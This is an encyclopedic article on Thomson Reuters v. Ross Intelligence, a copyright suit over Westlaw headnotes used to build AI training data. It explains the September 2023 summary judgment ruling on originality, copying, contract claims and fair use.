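# Thomson Reuters v. Ross: the 2023 summary judgment ruling and the jury trial that did not take place

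## The dispute and the motions before the court, 2020 to September 2023

Thomson Reuters v. Ross is an American copyright suit over AI training data. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw, accuses the startup Ross Intelligence of copying Westlaw's editorial summaries of court opinions to train a competing search engine. On 25 September 2023 Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023) that a jury should decide most of the case, including how far copyright protected the summaries and whether Ross had a defence of fair use, which permits some unlicensed copying.

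The law firm Loeb & Loeb, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GMBH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2023), called the 2023 summary judgment ruling the first published decision on the use of copyrighted material to train AI. Bibas revised the ruling in Thomson Reuters' favour in February 2025. The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit affirmed the revised ruling on 29 September 2026 in an opinion by Judge Montgomery-Reeves, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026).

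### Westlaw and Ross

Anyone may copy an American judicial opinion. Thomson Reuters claims no copyright in the opinions, and part of what it sells through Westlaw is help in finding the right one. Its attorney-editors read new opinions and write headnotes, short summaries of single points of law that Westlaw shows above the opinion. Clicking on a headnote takes the reader to the passage it summarises. Each headnote has a key number that places it in the Key Number System, Westlaw's scheme for sorting points of law by topic. Clicking on the key number lists cases that make the same point. In the complaint that opened the suit, Thomson Reuters (2020) gave the topic "Abandoned and Lost Property" as an example. Under its branch "Nature and elements", the heading "In general" alone held 603 cases.

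The editors follow written guidelines. As Montgomery-Reeves described them, a headnote should stay under 800 characters where possible and should generally follow the court's language, but it must also make sense to a reader who has not seen the opinion. Ross has relied on the instruction to follow the court's language as evidence that headnotes mostly repeat what judges wrote. Thomson Reuters' *Page Proof Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025), written for the later appeal, stresses that because a headnote must make sense on its own, the editor has to choose which facts to include and how to state the holding clearly.

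Ross grew out of a 2014 competition in which IBM invited University of Toronto students to build something with its Watson system. Andrew Arruda, Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio entered with a plan for a program that would answer legal research questions, and afterwards founded a company to develop it. According to ROSS Intelligence's *Redacted Page Proof Brief for Appellant* (2025), the company later replaced Watson with its own search engine. When a user typed a question in plain English, the software first ran a keyword search over Ross's store of about ten million opinions to collect passages that might be relevant. A trained model then ranked those passages by how well they answered the question, and the user saw the ranked list.

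Ross's tool returned only quotations. It was not generative AI, which writes new content, and it offered no summaries like those written by Westlaw's editors. Ross told the court that it wanted to "avoid human intermediated materials". It also sought Westlaw's customers and ran advertisements comparing the two products.

### How LegalEase and Ross made the training data

Ross already had the opinions, but to train the ranking model it also needed legal questions matched to passages, which were graded on how well they answered the questions. It first asked for a licence to use Westlaw, but Thomson Reuters refused because it does not let customers use Westlaw to develop a competing platform.

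Ross then turned to LegalEase Solutions, a company that did legal research and writing for clients and had subscribed to Westlaw since 2008. The contract's statement of work called for 120,000 memos, each with a research question and four to six quotations from case law that answered it. LawNext's *ROSS Comes Out Swinging, Vows To Fight Thomson Reuters Lawsuit* (2020) reported, after Ross released the statement of work, that it did not specify a research database. LegalEase and a subcontractor, Morae Global, produced about 25,000 memos, which the court papers call the Bulk Memos. Ross paid roughly a million dollars for them.

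Each Bulk Memo had one question and four to six passages from judicial opinions. The drafters graded a passage "great" if it answered the question completely, "good" if it did so mostly, "topical" if somewhat and "irrelevant" if not at all. They deliberately included poor answers because the model had to learn to tell them from useful ones.

LegalEase's drafters used Westlaw's headnotes to write the questions. Thomson Reuters reproduced part of the "Best Practices Guide for ROSS Intelligence", which told drafters to open a headnote and turn its statement into a question. In the guide's example, the headnote "Under Nevada law, abandonment of property may be inferred from acts done" became a question asking whether abandonment of property under Nevada law may be inferred from acts done. Another project guide called for one memo for every unique headnote under a key number, so a key number with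 42 headnotes would yield 42 memos.

That evidence looks bad for Ross, but LegalEase's guide also told the lawyers not to just copy and paste headnotes into the questions, as Bibas (2025) noted in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The headnotes seem to have shaped the answers too, since Montgomery-Reeves found that the "great" passage was most often the one Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnote. LegalEase made the memos partly by hand and, for a time, with a bot that scraped text from Westlaw.

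Ross's engineers then had to turn the memos into something a ranking model could use. ROSS Intelligence described the process this way:

1. Software removed common words such as "is" and "of" and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, so that "swam" and "swimming" both became "swim".
2. It converted the text into numbers that reflected grammar, meaning and context. A plain keyword match cannot tell "the dog chased the cat" from "the cat chased the dog"; these numbers were meant to.
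3. It described each passage by 27 "features", numerical signals of how well the passage answered its question, and attached a label from 0 to 3 for the grade.
4. Ross used the features and labels to train LambdaMART, an open-source ranking model, to put passages in order for questions it had never met.

The 2023 opinion gives a shorter account, in which Ross encoded the language as numerical data and ran it through a "Featurizer" that performed calculations on the text. Ross's counsel later told the court that the company had used 80% of the memos for initial training and kept 20% to validate the results. Ross also maintains that the trained model did not retain the wording of the questions and answers. All of this is Ross's account, and in 2023 the parties disputed, among other things, how the system worked.

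LegalEase also sent Ross a list of 91 legal topics from the Key Number System. Ross admitted that it "considered" the list when it drew up 38 topics of its own for the Classifier Project, an experiment it later abandoned. LegalEase sent 500 judicial opinions as well, with Westlaw's headnotes, key numbers and other annotations still attached. Ross said it did nothing with the opinions.

### The suit and Ross's closure

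Thomson Reuters noticed the project through LegalEase's account. LegalEase had averaged about 6,000 Westlaw transactions a month, counting every search and every document viewed, printed, downloaded or emailed. The monthly figure began to climb around July 2017 and reached about 236,000. Westlaw's investigators saw signs of a bot going through the Key Number System, and Thomson Reuters ended LegalEase's contract in January 2018.

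Thomson Reuters sued LegalEase first, in Minnesota. That case ended in May 2020 with a consent judgment and an injunction, in which LegalEase agreed not to reproduce Westlaw content, use bots on the service or share its passwords. Two days later, as Ambrogi (2020) reported, Thomson Reuters sued Ross in the federal district court in Delaware. The complaint, filed on 6 May 2020 with a demand for a jury, claimed copyright infringement, both by Ross itself and through LegalEase. It also claimed tortious interference with contract, meaning that Ross had wrongly induced LegalEase to break its agreement with Westlaw. Thomson Reuters asked for damages and an injunction.

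ROSS Intelligence (2020) answered the next day. "We never asked for or used proprietary data from Westlaw," said Arruda, then its chief executive. Ross published emails in which one of its engineers complained that LegalEase was sending cases with Westlaw headnotes, which he called "added noise", and the project lead asked LegalEase for cases without the extra material. The emails support Ross's claim that it had no use for annotated opinions, but they do not show where LegalEase's drafters got the wording of their questions, which became the core of the case.

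In ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020), dated 11 December, the founders said that the company was shutting down because the suit had kept it from raising money. The platform went offline on 31 January 2021, but Ross had insurance for its legal costs and continued to defend the suit. Thomson Reuters has since disputed that the suit caused the shutdown.

BetaKit reported that Ross had filed a counterclaim and withdrawn an earlier motion to dismiss part of Thomson Reuters' case. National Magazine's *The battle for legal information* summarised Ross's antitrust argument as a claim that Westlaw acted as a monopoly by claiming copyright over headnotes. Bibas handled the antitrust claims separately, according to LawNext, and they played no part in the September 2023 ruling.

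Bibas sat on the Third Circuit, which hears appeals from the Delaware federal trial court. He presided over this case "by designation", meaning that he was an appeal judge serving temporarily on the trial court.

### The legal tests and the five motions

Thomson Reuters moved for summary judgment on 22 December 2022, and Ross brought motions of its own. A court may grant summary judgment, a ruling without trial, only if there is no genuine dispute about any material fact and the law favours the party asking for it. A dispute is genuine if a reasonable jury could resolve it for either side, and a fact is material if it could affect the outcome. The judge must view the facts in the light most favourable to the party opposing the motion. Because each side gets the benefit of the doubt against the other's motion, both can lose when they move on the same question, which then goes to trial.

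Bibas set out five motions.

| Subject | Moving party | What the motion sought |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright infringement | Thomson Reuters | A ruling that Ross infringed, on 2,830 Bulk Memos only |
| Fair use | Thomson Reuters | A ruling that Ross's defence failed |
| Fair use | Ross | A ruling that the defence succeeded |
| Tortious interference | Thomson Reuters | A ruling that Ross was liable for LegalEase's breaches of contract |
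| Preemption | Ross | A ruling that federal copyright law displaced the contract-based claim |

Thomson Reuters contended that all of the roughly 25,000 memos contained copies. It moved for summary judgment on 2,830 of them because it believed Ross's expert had conceded the copying in those.

To prove infringement, Thomson Reuters had to establish three elements:

- ownership of a valid copyright, which requires originality: independent creation and at least a minimal degree of creativity;
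- actual copying, meaning that the defendant used the protected work in making its own;
- substantial similarity, which asks whether an ordinary user would see the copy as taking the original's protected expression.

A defendant who arrives at similar words independently has not infringed, however close the match.

Even a proven infringement claim fails if the use was fair. Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors for a court to weigh:

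- why and how the defendant used the copyrighted work, including whether the use was commercial;
- what kind of work it is, for example factual or imaginative;
- how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work.

Bibas treated the first and fourth factors as the most important. Applying the factors is mainly legal work, but the answer can depend on facts about the copying or the market, which a jury normally decides.

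By then, both sides agreed that Ross had asked for a licence and failed to get one, that LegalEase had access to Westlaw, and that Ross had used the memos to train a commercial product that competed with Westlaw. Ross did not dispute that it had stored the memos on its servers and made further copies while processing them.

The parties disagreed about what the memos contained. Thomson Reuters said that the questions were essentially headnotes with question marks at the end. Ross admitted that headnotes had influenced the questions but said that lawyers had drafted them, and that any close resemblance came from the judicial opinions, which were free to all. The parties also disagreed about how much of a headnote was the editor's own expression, and how much Ross knew about LegalEase's methods or could control them. Ross told the judge that its software had studied the questions and answers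 only to find patterns in legal language, while Thomson Reuters said that Ross had copied the creative decisions of Westlaw's editors because it wanted its AI to replicate them.

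## The September 2023 ruling on headnotes, copying and contracts

### One registration and thousands of headnotes

Ross had one defence that did not depend on how closely the memos matched the headnotes. It argued that Thomson Reuters had registered Westlaw as a single work, a compilation that included hundreds of thousands of headnotes and key numbers, so a few thousand copied items were too small a share of that work to infringe.

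Bibas rejected the argument because a copyright in a compilation extends to any pieces that qualify for copyright themselves. He cited *Feist v. Rural* (1991), a Supreme Court case about telephone listings, for the rule that others may take the facts from a compilation but not the exact words its author used to present them. A copyright owner must register before suing in federal court, but it can then sue over every protected part of the registered work.

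The cases Ross relied on involved plaintiffs who owned only the copyright in an arrangement, which lawyers call a "thin" copyright. In one, from 2006, the plaintiff had selected and organised state legal forms that anyone was free to use. The defendant copied 61% of them but did not infringe, because its collection was not the same selection. Bibas thought the Key Number System was similar to the works in these cases, since it arranges opinions that Thomson Reuters does not own. The comparison did not fit the headnotes, because they are short works written by the company's own editors and each could have its own copyright.

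He therefore had to consider infringement one headnote at a time. Ross could not rely on having copied only a small part of Westlaw, because anyone who copies a whole headnote has copied a whole work. But the approach also made the case harder for Thomson Reuters to prove, since it now needed evidence about the wording of individual headnotes.

### Whether the headnotes and key numbers were original

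In *Matthew Bender & Co. v. West Publ'g Co*, a dispute with the publisher that is now part of Thomson Reuters, Judge Jacobs (1998) listed headnotes among the "independently composed features" that West added to opinions. But an editor can compose a headnote independently and still take most of its words from the judge, and the court faced this difficulty in 2023.

Under Bibas's test, Thomson Reuters owned a valid copyright in a headnote if it differed more than trivially from the wording of the judicial opinion, but not if it merely copied that wording.

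Thomson Reuters relied on its editors' judgment, while Ross pointed to the company's house rules about following the court's language. Both could be right, since an editor might choose a passage carefully and then keep the judge's wording. Neither argument was enough to determine how original any particular headnote was. Bibas found a genuine factual dispute and left it to the jury. In 2025 he decided that he had given too much weight to overlapping words, and held that every headnote was original.

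The same dispute also affected the issue of copying. If a headnote repeated an opinion almost word for word, Thomson Reuters would have little or no copyright in it, and a Bulk Memo question that resembled both could have taken its wording from the opinion, which LegalEase was free to use. If the editor had substantially reworded the opinion, the copyright would be stronger, and a question with the editor's wording would be hard to explain unless the drafter had used the headnote.

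The parties' arguments about the Key Number System concerned its arrangement instead of its wording. Thomson Reuters said that its employees made creative decisions in updating and maintaining it, and that no competitor had a similar system. Ross replied that a rote computer program made most of the decisions and that the top-level topics largely followed the subjects of law school courses. The law requires only a little originality in an arrangement, but Bibas thought the parties disagreed about facts that determined whether the system met even that standard. He left it to the jury to decide whether copyright protected the system and, if so, to what extent.

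### Comparing a question, a headnote and an opinion

To find out what LegalEase's drafters had copied, someone had to compare the memo question, the headnote and the passage in the opinion. The real questions and headnotes are under seal, so Bibas invented an example for his 2025 opinion, based on a sentence in *Feist* that defines originality. The three versions in his example differ slightly.

| Part of the sentence | Opinion | Headnote | Memo question |
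| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | "Original, as the term is used in copyright" | "Originality, for copyright purposes" | Same words as the headnote |
| Independent creation | Mentions the author and draws a contrast with copying from other works | Leaves out both | Leaves out both |
| Creativity | "possesses at least some minimal degree" | "has some minimal degree" | Same words as the headnote |

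Wherever the headnote's wording differs from the opinion's, the question matches the headnote. A drafter who had read only the opinion would probably not have made all the same changes, so this is good evidence that the drafter worked from the headnote. If the question had used "possesses at least", the opinion would have been the more likely source.

The example is less helpful to Thomson Reuters on originality. The imaginary editor shortened the sentence and used a few plainer words, but the definition and its main phrase are still the Supreme Court's. Under the 2023 test, a jury might have found those changes trivial. If so, the drafter would have copied a headnote without taking anything Thomson Reuters owned.

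### Copying without a finding of substantial similarity

Bibas could decide actual copying himself because it concerns only how the memos were made. A plaintiff can prove it with direct evidence, or by showing that the defendant had access to the work and produced something similar enough to suggest copying. Thomson Reuters had both kinds of proof. LegalEase admitted copying at least parts of headnotes, and Ross did not dispute that LegalEase had access to them. (*Of Artificial Intelligence and Untidy Facts*, an alert from the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp, attributes the admission to Ross, but the opinion attributes it to LegalEase.) Bibas concluded that no reasonable jury could deny that the similarities pointed to some copying.

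That did not settle how much of the editors' own expression the drafters took, which is a question of substantial similarity. The comparison must exclude anything that both the memo question and the headnote took from the judge's opinion. The ordinary users here are lawyers, who may notice differences that other readers would miss. Judges usually leave substantial similarity to a jury, and the Third Circuit has generally not found experts useful in deciding it.

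Thomson Reuters tried to get around the problem by relying on Ross's own expert, whom the 2025 opinion names as Barbara Frederiksen-Cross. She had collected the more than 25,000 memo questions and paired each with the most similar headnote, then paired each headnote with the most similar passage in the corresponding judicial opinion. She rated the similarity of each pair on a scale of one to five.

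In 2,830 cases she rated the question a close match for the headnote but did not rate the headnote a verbatim or near-verbatim copy of the opinion. Thomson Reuters based its motion on this supposed concession. The batch left out headnotes from before 1927, which were no longer in copyright.

Her ratings make copying look likely, but they fall well short of an admission of infringement. Even when a headnote is not a near-verbatim copy, much of its wording may still come from the judge, and she did not work out how much of each match came only from the editor's contribution. She also took no position on whether an ordinary user would find the question and the headnote substantially similar. Neither of her two scores directly compared the question with the opinion, which Ross needed to show that the drafter's words had come from the judge.

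### What happened to the 2,830 headnotes

Ross first objected that 1,623 of the 2,830 headnotes were not properly in the case. Bibas had earlier ordered Thomson Reuters to state "what, precisely, was copied", and its answer listed thousands of headnotes but not these. Thomson Reuters argued that it had identified the relevant memos, and that the memos referred to the cases containing the headnotes. Bibas rejected this argument. He had issued the order because Thomson Reuters had produced whole cases and left Ross to work out which headnotes it meant. He excluded the 1,623 from summary judgment, leaving 1,207.

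The exclusion was rather hard on Thomson Reuters, which had filed its list on the same day that Ross filed the expert's report and so could not study her ratings first. Bibas accepted this point in 2025 and let the 1,623 back in.

For 1,019 of the remaining headnotes, Ross supplied the comparison missing from the expert's scores, offering evidence that the opinion either had the same text as the headnote or was closer to the memo question than the headnote was. Thomson Reuters objected that Ross had not disclosed its expert's method. Bibas replied that the test required little science, quoting the Supreme Court's phrase "good eyes and common sense". He left these headnotes for trial because a reasonable jury could agree with either side.

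Ross's only argument about the remaining 188 headnotes was that they were a tiny fraction of Westlaw's compilation, an argument Bibas had already rejected. He declined to go through the entries and make Ross's case for it, and ruled that each headnote was substantially similar to its memo question.

Thomson Reuters had not proved infringement even for the 188 headnotes. A jury still had to decide whether they contained protected expression. Thomson Reuters would then have to establish that Ross was liable for the copying and overcome the fair use defence. Bibas's ruling on the 188 was also based more on Ross's failure to contest them than on close study of the texts. He did not compare the headnotes individually until he revised the decision in 2025.

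### Whether Ross was responsible for the copying

LegalEase and its subcontractor had written the memos, so Thomson Reuters offered three theories of why Ross should be liable. Bibas sent all three to trial.

Direct liability concerned the copies Ross made when it stored and processed the memos. Ross did not dispute making them, and holding a copy on a server counts as copying. But those copies could infringe only if the memos themselves contained protected expression taken without permission. As Bibas put it, "making a copy of a non-copy is not copyright infringement." Direct liability therefore depended on the unresolved dispute over originality and similarity.

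For contributory liability, Thomson Reuters had to prove that Ross knew of LegalEase's infringement and induced or materially contributed to it. There was strong evidence that Ross knew LegalEase was using Westlaw. But a client might expect any legal research company to use Westlaw, and using it is not infringement. Ross also had evidence that it did not know of any infringement and never specifically told LegalEase to use Westlaw.

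Thomson Reuters argued that everything LegalEase did on Westlaw after breaking its licence was copyright infringement, so if Ross knew of the breach, it also knew of the infringement. Bibas thought this confused breach of contract with copyright infringement. Breaking a licence infringes copyright only if the act itself violates one of the owner's rights under copyright law. Nobody seriously claimed that LegalEase had permission to copy headnotes for Ross, but the lack of permission did not establish that it had copied anything protected by copyright.

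Vicarious liability requires a direct financial interest in the infringement and the right and ability to supervise or control it. Ross did not deny the financial interest, since it had used the memos to train its main product. The parties disagreed about control, which depends on what a defendant can do in practice. Thomson Reuters had testimony that Ross dictated LegalEase's methods. Ross answered with evidence that LegalEase was secretive and resisted close management.

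### The three contract claims

Thomson Reuters also said Ross had induced LegalEase to break three terms of its Westlaw contract, which banned using Westlaw to build a competing product, scraping it with a bot and sharing passwords. Ross argued that federal copyright law preempted, or displaced, all three claims.

The Copyright Act preempts a state-law claim that covers material within the subject matter of copyright and protects rights equivalent to those in section 106, such as the rights to reproduce, distribute and display a work. Courts ask whether the state claim requires proof of an element that a copyright claim does not. Almost every claim has such an extra element, even if only proof of damages, so the element must make the claim different in kind from a copyright claim.

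Bibas held that the claim about the competing product was preempted. The contract term barred LegalEase from selling, distributing, storing or transferring Westlaw data in bulk, or in any way that could substitute for Westlaw's products. The competitive threat it dealt with was copying, although Thomson Reuters presented it as a rule about competition. Copyright law already covers most of these acts, and courts consider bulk copying and substitution when they decide fair use. Bibas distinguished the cases Thomson Reuters cited, in which similar claims had survived, because they involved limits on how a customer could use material rather than on copying it.

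The claims about bots and passwords survived. Running a bot on Westlaw could breach the contract even if the bot copied nothing, although Thomson Reuters could not use this claim to recover for harm caused by copying. A company may also restrict access to a service it charges for, even if none of the content is copyrighted. Thomson Reuters could therefore still win on these two claims if the jury found that the headnotes were not original.

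To succeed, Thomson Reuters had to prove five things: a contract between Westlaw and LegalEase, Ross's knowledge of the contract and its terms, an intentional act by Ross that was a significant cause of the breach, a lack of justification, and harm. The parties agreed that there was a contract. Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters on harm, because without the bot and the shared passwords LegalEase would have had to buy more subscriptions or keep its existing ones longer. He left the other three points for trial.

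There was considerable evidence that Ross knew the contract terms. It had tried to get a Westlaw contract itself, an investor had sent it the terms and conditions, and one of its executives had posed as an individual practitioner to see the terms of use. Ross executives had also discussed particular provisions by email. Ross answered that much of this happened well after its work with LegalEase, and that it had seen only the Canadian agreement and never LegalEase's own contract, which might have had different terms. Thomson Reuters replied that its agreements were public, materially the same and rarely if ever changed. Bibas thought a jury should decide whether Ross knew the substance of the bot and password terms.

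Bibas was less sure that Ross had meant LegalEase to break its contract terms. Ross wanted the memos and probably knew that LegalEase was using Westlaw, but that did not prove that it knew about the bot or the shared passwords. Thomson Reuters also complained that Ross had hired LegalEase to get round its refusal to grant Ross a licence. Bibas replied that exploiting a loophole is not always the same as breaking the rules, and that whether Ross's conduct was justified depended largely on what it had known and done.

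### The defences Ross lost

Bibas granted Thomson Reuters summary judgment on several smaller defences that Ross had raised. Ross had already stopped pressing those based on the First Amendment and on the first-sale rule, which lets the owner of a lawful copy resell it. Its defence of laches, or unreasonable delay in suing, failed because laches does not apply to the copyright claim and Thomson Reuters had brought the contract claim promptly.

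Loeb & Loeb noted that most of Ross's other defences largely repeated arguments it had made elsewhere. For consent, waiver, estoppel, acquiescence and licence, Ross cited a provision on fair use in Westlaw's terms, which would help only if its use was fair. It also argued that LegalEase was to blame for any harm, but offered no evidence beyond its answer to the contract claims. Finally, Ross claimed that Thomson Reuters did not own the headnotes because they were identical to public law. Thomson Reuters had produced its copyright registrations, and Bibas treated the rest of the argument as part of the originality dispute, where Ross could still put it to the jury.

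## The September 2023 ruling on fair use and how lawyers read it

Both sides asked Bibas to decide the fair use defence without a trial. He denied both motions and left all four statutory factors to the jury. His comments on how some of the factors might be decided mostly favoured Ross.

### Commercial purpose and transformative use

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use. A commercial purpose weighs against fair use. A transformative use, one with a further purpose or different character from the original's, weighs in favour, and the more transformative it is, the less a commercial purpose matters. Ross's use was commercial because Ross wanted to sell a product that competed with Westlaw.

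Thomson Reuters argued that Ross's commercial purpose should count heavily against it, and cited *Warhol v. Goldsmith*, which the Supreme Court had decided in May 2023. In that case, the Warhol Foundation had licensed a portrait of Prince to a magazine, and Andy Warhol had based the portrait on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. The Court ruled against the foundation and emphasised that its use was commercial. Bibas declined to "overread one decision". The Court had accepted that a transformative use can outweigh a commercial purpose, and in *Warhol* both factors weighed against fair use.

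Bibas gave more weight to *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 U.S. Supreme Court case about software. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from Oracle's Java platform so that programmers who already knew Java's commands could use them to write for Android phones. The Court held that this was fair use, although Google had made a vast amount of money from Android. Bibas thought the technological setting was much closer to Ross's. The comparison is limited because Google copied an interface that programmers had learned to operate, whereas headnotes are written explanations of the law. But the case establishes that commercial copying in a new technology can be fair.

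Thomson Reuters said that Ross had used Westlaw's syntheses of the law to build another platform that synthesises the law. Ross said that headnotes comment on opinions, while its own tool answered questions in the judge's words, without commentary. It also said that its software had changed the headnotes beyond recognition.

Thomson Reuters also argued that Ross had acted in bad faith by turning to LegalEase after failing to get a licence. Bibas gave this no weight. The Supreme Court had said in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose*, a 1994 case about a song parody, that a fair use needs no permission, so being refused permission does not count against the user.

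### The video game cases

Ross's best argument on the first factor was that its copying was intermediate, meaning a step in making a product that does not contain the copied expression. Ross relied on two video game cases from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

In the earlier case, Accolade wanted to sell games for Sega's Genesis console without a licence. Its engineers bought three Sega game cartridges, converted the machine-readable code into human-readable form, and compared the printouts to find out what a game needed to run on the console. They put those requirements in a manual. Accolade said it relied only on the manual after that, and that its games contained 20 to 25 bytes of Sega's code out of at least 500,000.

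In *Sega Enterprises Ltd. v. Accolade Inc.*, Judge Reinhardt (1992) held that copies made while developing a product can infringe regardless of what the finished product contains. But he also held that disassembling code is fair use if there is no other way to reach its unprotected elements and the copier has a legitimate reason for wanting them.

*Sony v. Connectix* (2000) was closer to Ross's situation in one respect, because the new product did much the same job as the old one. Connectix copied Sony's software to learn how it worked, then made its own platform for playing games designed for Sony's console. The court called the platform "a wholly new product" and noted that it contained no infringing material. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court cited both *Connectix* and *Sega* with approval, and described the copying in *Sega* as a preliminary step towards a competing product.

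Thomson Reuters replied that Accolade and Connectix had copied software to study its functions or make something compatible with it, whereas Ross wanted to replicate the editors' creative decisions. It also argued that turning headnotes into numbers was a kind of translation, and copyright owners have the right to control translations as derivative works. Ross answered that the translation was only a minor step, as it had been when Accolade's programmers translated Sega's code.

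Bibas made the outcome depend on what Ross's software had done with the headnotes, and he left that question to the jury. If the software had only analyzed their language patterns to learn how to produce quotations from opinions, the copying was transformative. If Ross had used the headnotes' untransformed text to make its AI reproduce the editors' creative drafting, the video game cases would not help Ross.

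The passages rated "great" were usually the ones that Westlaw's editors had linked to the headnotes, so Ross's model could also have learned what the editors considered a good statement of a legal point, while showing users only what judges had written. Thomson Reuters would call that replicating creative decisions, and Ross would call it learning patterns. Bibas's reference to "creative drafting" seems to favour Ross, but a jury would have needed clearer instructions.

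The comparison with *Sega* has another weakness. Accolade had to copy the code to understand its unprotected parts, but Ross already had the opinions, and LegalEase's lawyers could have written questions from the opinions without reading the headnotes. Bibas did not discuss this difference under the first factor in 2023, and he rejected the intermediate-copying argument in 2025.

Copyright scholars disagreed about that later decision. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, saw "no obvious way to distinguish" Ross's training from the uses in earlier cases on search engines and plagiarism detection, except that Ross had built a direct competitor. Fifteen law professors supported Thomson Reuters on appeal in Aistars, Brauneis and colleagues' *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors* (2025).

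### The nature of headnotes and the amount copied

The second factor is the nature of the copyrighted work. Copying is more likely to be fair when the original is informational than when it is imaginative. Bibas thought the Key Number System was far from the core of copyright because it is a way to arrange information. He thought headnotes were somewhat closer to that core. Editors choose which points to summarise and how to phrase them, but they generally have to pick out the main points of law and stay near the court's language. He compared their work to news reporting, in which copyright protects the report but not the facts.

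This factor therefore seemed to favour Ross, although the jury still had to decide how original the headnotes were. Bibas also noted that the nature of the work has rarely mattered much in fair use cases. In *Some Comments on Today's Thomson Reuters v. Ross Copyright Ruling*, Goldman (2025) objected when the judge discounted the factor again in the revised decision. Goldman argued that the factor is critical for works like headnotes because it leaves people room to copy fact-like material that has somehow qualified for copyright.

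The third factor is how much the defendant took and how important that part was to the original. How much was taken depends on what counts as the whole work. In *Google v. Oracle*, the Supreme Court illustrated this with a short story that is one sentence long. If the story appears in a book, someone who copies that sentence has taken very little of the book but all of the story.

Bibas treated each headnote as a separate work, as he had on infringement, which was better for Thomson Reuters. But he said that the heart of a headnote is its original expression, not its link to a passage in the opinion. Courts had repeatedly allowed even word-for-word intermediate copying where the public never saw the copy. The ruling's strongest indication that Ross might win was Bibas's statement that, if Ross's tool worked as the company claimed, its use was "likely fair use because it produces only the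 opinion, not the original expression."

The jury would have to decide how the tool worked, what it produced, and whether Ross had copied more than it needed. Thomson Reuters said Ross had copied far more, while Ross said it needed a large and varied set of examples to train its AI effectively. Under Bibas's test, Ross had to show that the scale of the copying was "practically necessary" and furthered a transformative purpose, but it did not have to justify each headnote.

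Morrison Foerster's *Reuters v. ROSS* points out that this could require Ross to show that it needed those particular headnotes, headnotes in general, or only a great deal of data. AI developers can usually prove the last most easily, since they rarely depend on any single document. The firm's lawyers thought it would be surprising if a developer who wanted particular works for their unique value had a better defence than one who just needed a lot of text.

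### The market for Westlaw and the market for its data

The fourth factor is the effect on the market for the original and for works derived from it. Thomson Reuters said that Ross had always planned to build a substitute for Westlaw, and that some of Ross's customers had cancelled their Westlaw subscriptions. Ross argued that it had used headnotes as a "means to locate judicial opinions" and did not compete in the market for headnotes themselves, according to a Reuters report that BusinessWorld reprinted as *Thomson Reuters AI copyright dispute must go to trial, judge says*.

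Both companies sold legal research platforms, and Bibas treated their competition as undisputed. He held only that this competition did not settle whether Ross's product was a substitute for Westlaw. He reasoned that if Ross's use was transformative, it might have created a new kind of research platform with a different purpose, which would not be a substitute. Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp misread the ruling when it wrote that Bibas had rejected the argument that Ross was a direct competitor.

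Under this reasoning, the market question depends heavily on the first factor. A lawyer who cancels Westlaw after buying Ross has replaced one with the other, however a court describes the purpose of the copying. But copyright does not protect a company from every loss of customers, so Thomson Reuters would need to connect the lost sales to the expression LegalEase copied. If the lawyer switched because Ross had a better search engine, the loss may have little to do with the wording of the headnotes.

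Thomson Reuters also claimed to have lost licensing revenue because Ross obtained Westlaw content through LegalEase. It said there was a growing market for AI training data, and pointed to the more than one million dollars Ross had paid for the Bulk Memos. Ross replied that Thomson Reuters had never sold its data for this purpose and never would. Bibas thought a reasonable jury could agree with either side.

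The payment shows that Ross was willing to pay for training data, but not how much it would have paid for the headnotes alone, because the price of a little over $40 per memo covered the graded passages as well as the question. Counting lost licence fees also risks circular reasoning. As the Supreme Court noted in *Google v. Oracle*, a copyright owner can always say that it lost the chance to charge for the use in dispute. Thomson Reuters had a better answer to this objection if a market for legal training data already existed.

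Bibas then turned to the public benefit, which *Google v. Oracle* had considered as part of the market factor. Ross's platform might give people cheaper access to the law, or it might discourage companies from writing material like headnotes. He asked whether it was in the public benefit "to allow AI to be trained with copyrighted material", but did not answer. He thought the ordinary fair use questions would capture most of the value of any particular AI system, and that a separate assessment was "unlikely to be useful yet". Since each side had a plausible account, he left the fourth factor and the final decision on fair use to the jury.

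### Whether fair use was a question for the jury

That last step is hard to reconcile with *Google v. Oracle*. The Supreme Court held there that the ultimate question of fair use is mainly legal work, though a jury may decide subsidiary facts. Parties have no constitutional right to have a jury resolve the defence, and an appeal court decides afresh whether the facts amount to fair use.

Bibas quoted the passage about legal work and subsidiary facts, then sent everything to the jury. Most of the disputes he listed were partly factual and partly legal.

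| Dispute | Facts a jury could find | Legal judgment about those facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ross's software | What the model learned from and what users saw | Whether the use was transformative |
| Headnotes | How editors write them and how often they keep the judge's words | How close they are to the core of copyright |
| Amount copied | How many headnotes LegalEase used and whether Ross could have managed with fewer | Whether the amount was reasonable for the purpose |
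| Substitution | Which customers left Westlaw, and why | Whether copyright protects against that loss |
| Training data | Whether anyone sold such data and whether Thomson Reuters would have done so | Whether a potential market for the disputed use should count |
| Public benefit | Likely effects on the cost of research and on investment in headnotes | How to weigh those effects against each other |

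The best reason for a trial was the dispute over Ross's software, because engineers could testify about it and their testimony might change the result. But less was in doubt than Bibas implied. He wrote in his own account of the undisputed background that Ross set out to build a tool that returned quotations. Even if the jury agreed that the tool did so, someone would still have to decide whether learning from headnotes for that purpose was transformative, which is mostly a legal judgment.

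Bibas was permitted to involve a jury in 2023. In *Google v. Oracle*, a jury had decided fair use in Google's favour, and the Supreme Court did not say that this was improper. But a simple yes-or-no verdict in the Ross case would have been difficult to review. In *Google*, the Court repeatedly had to consider what the jury "could have found" about the market. Bibas could have avoided this by asking the jury specific factual questions and applying the law to its answers himself. By 2025 he had concluded that the undisputed facts pushed the case "squarely into the legal realm" (quoted in Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case*, 2025).

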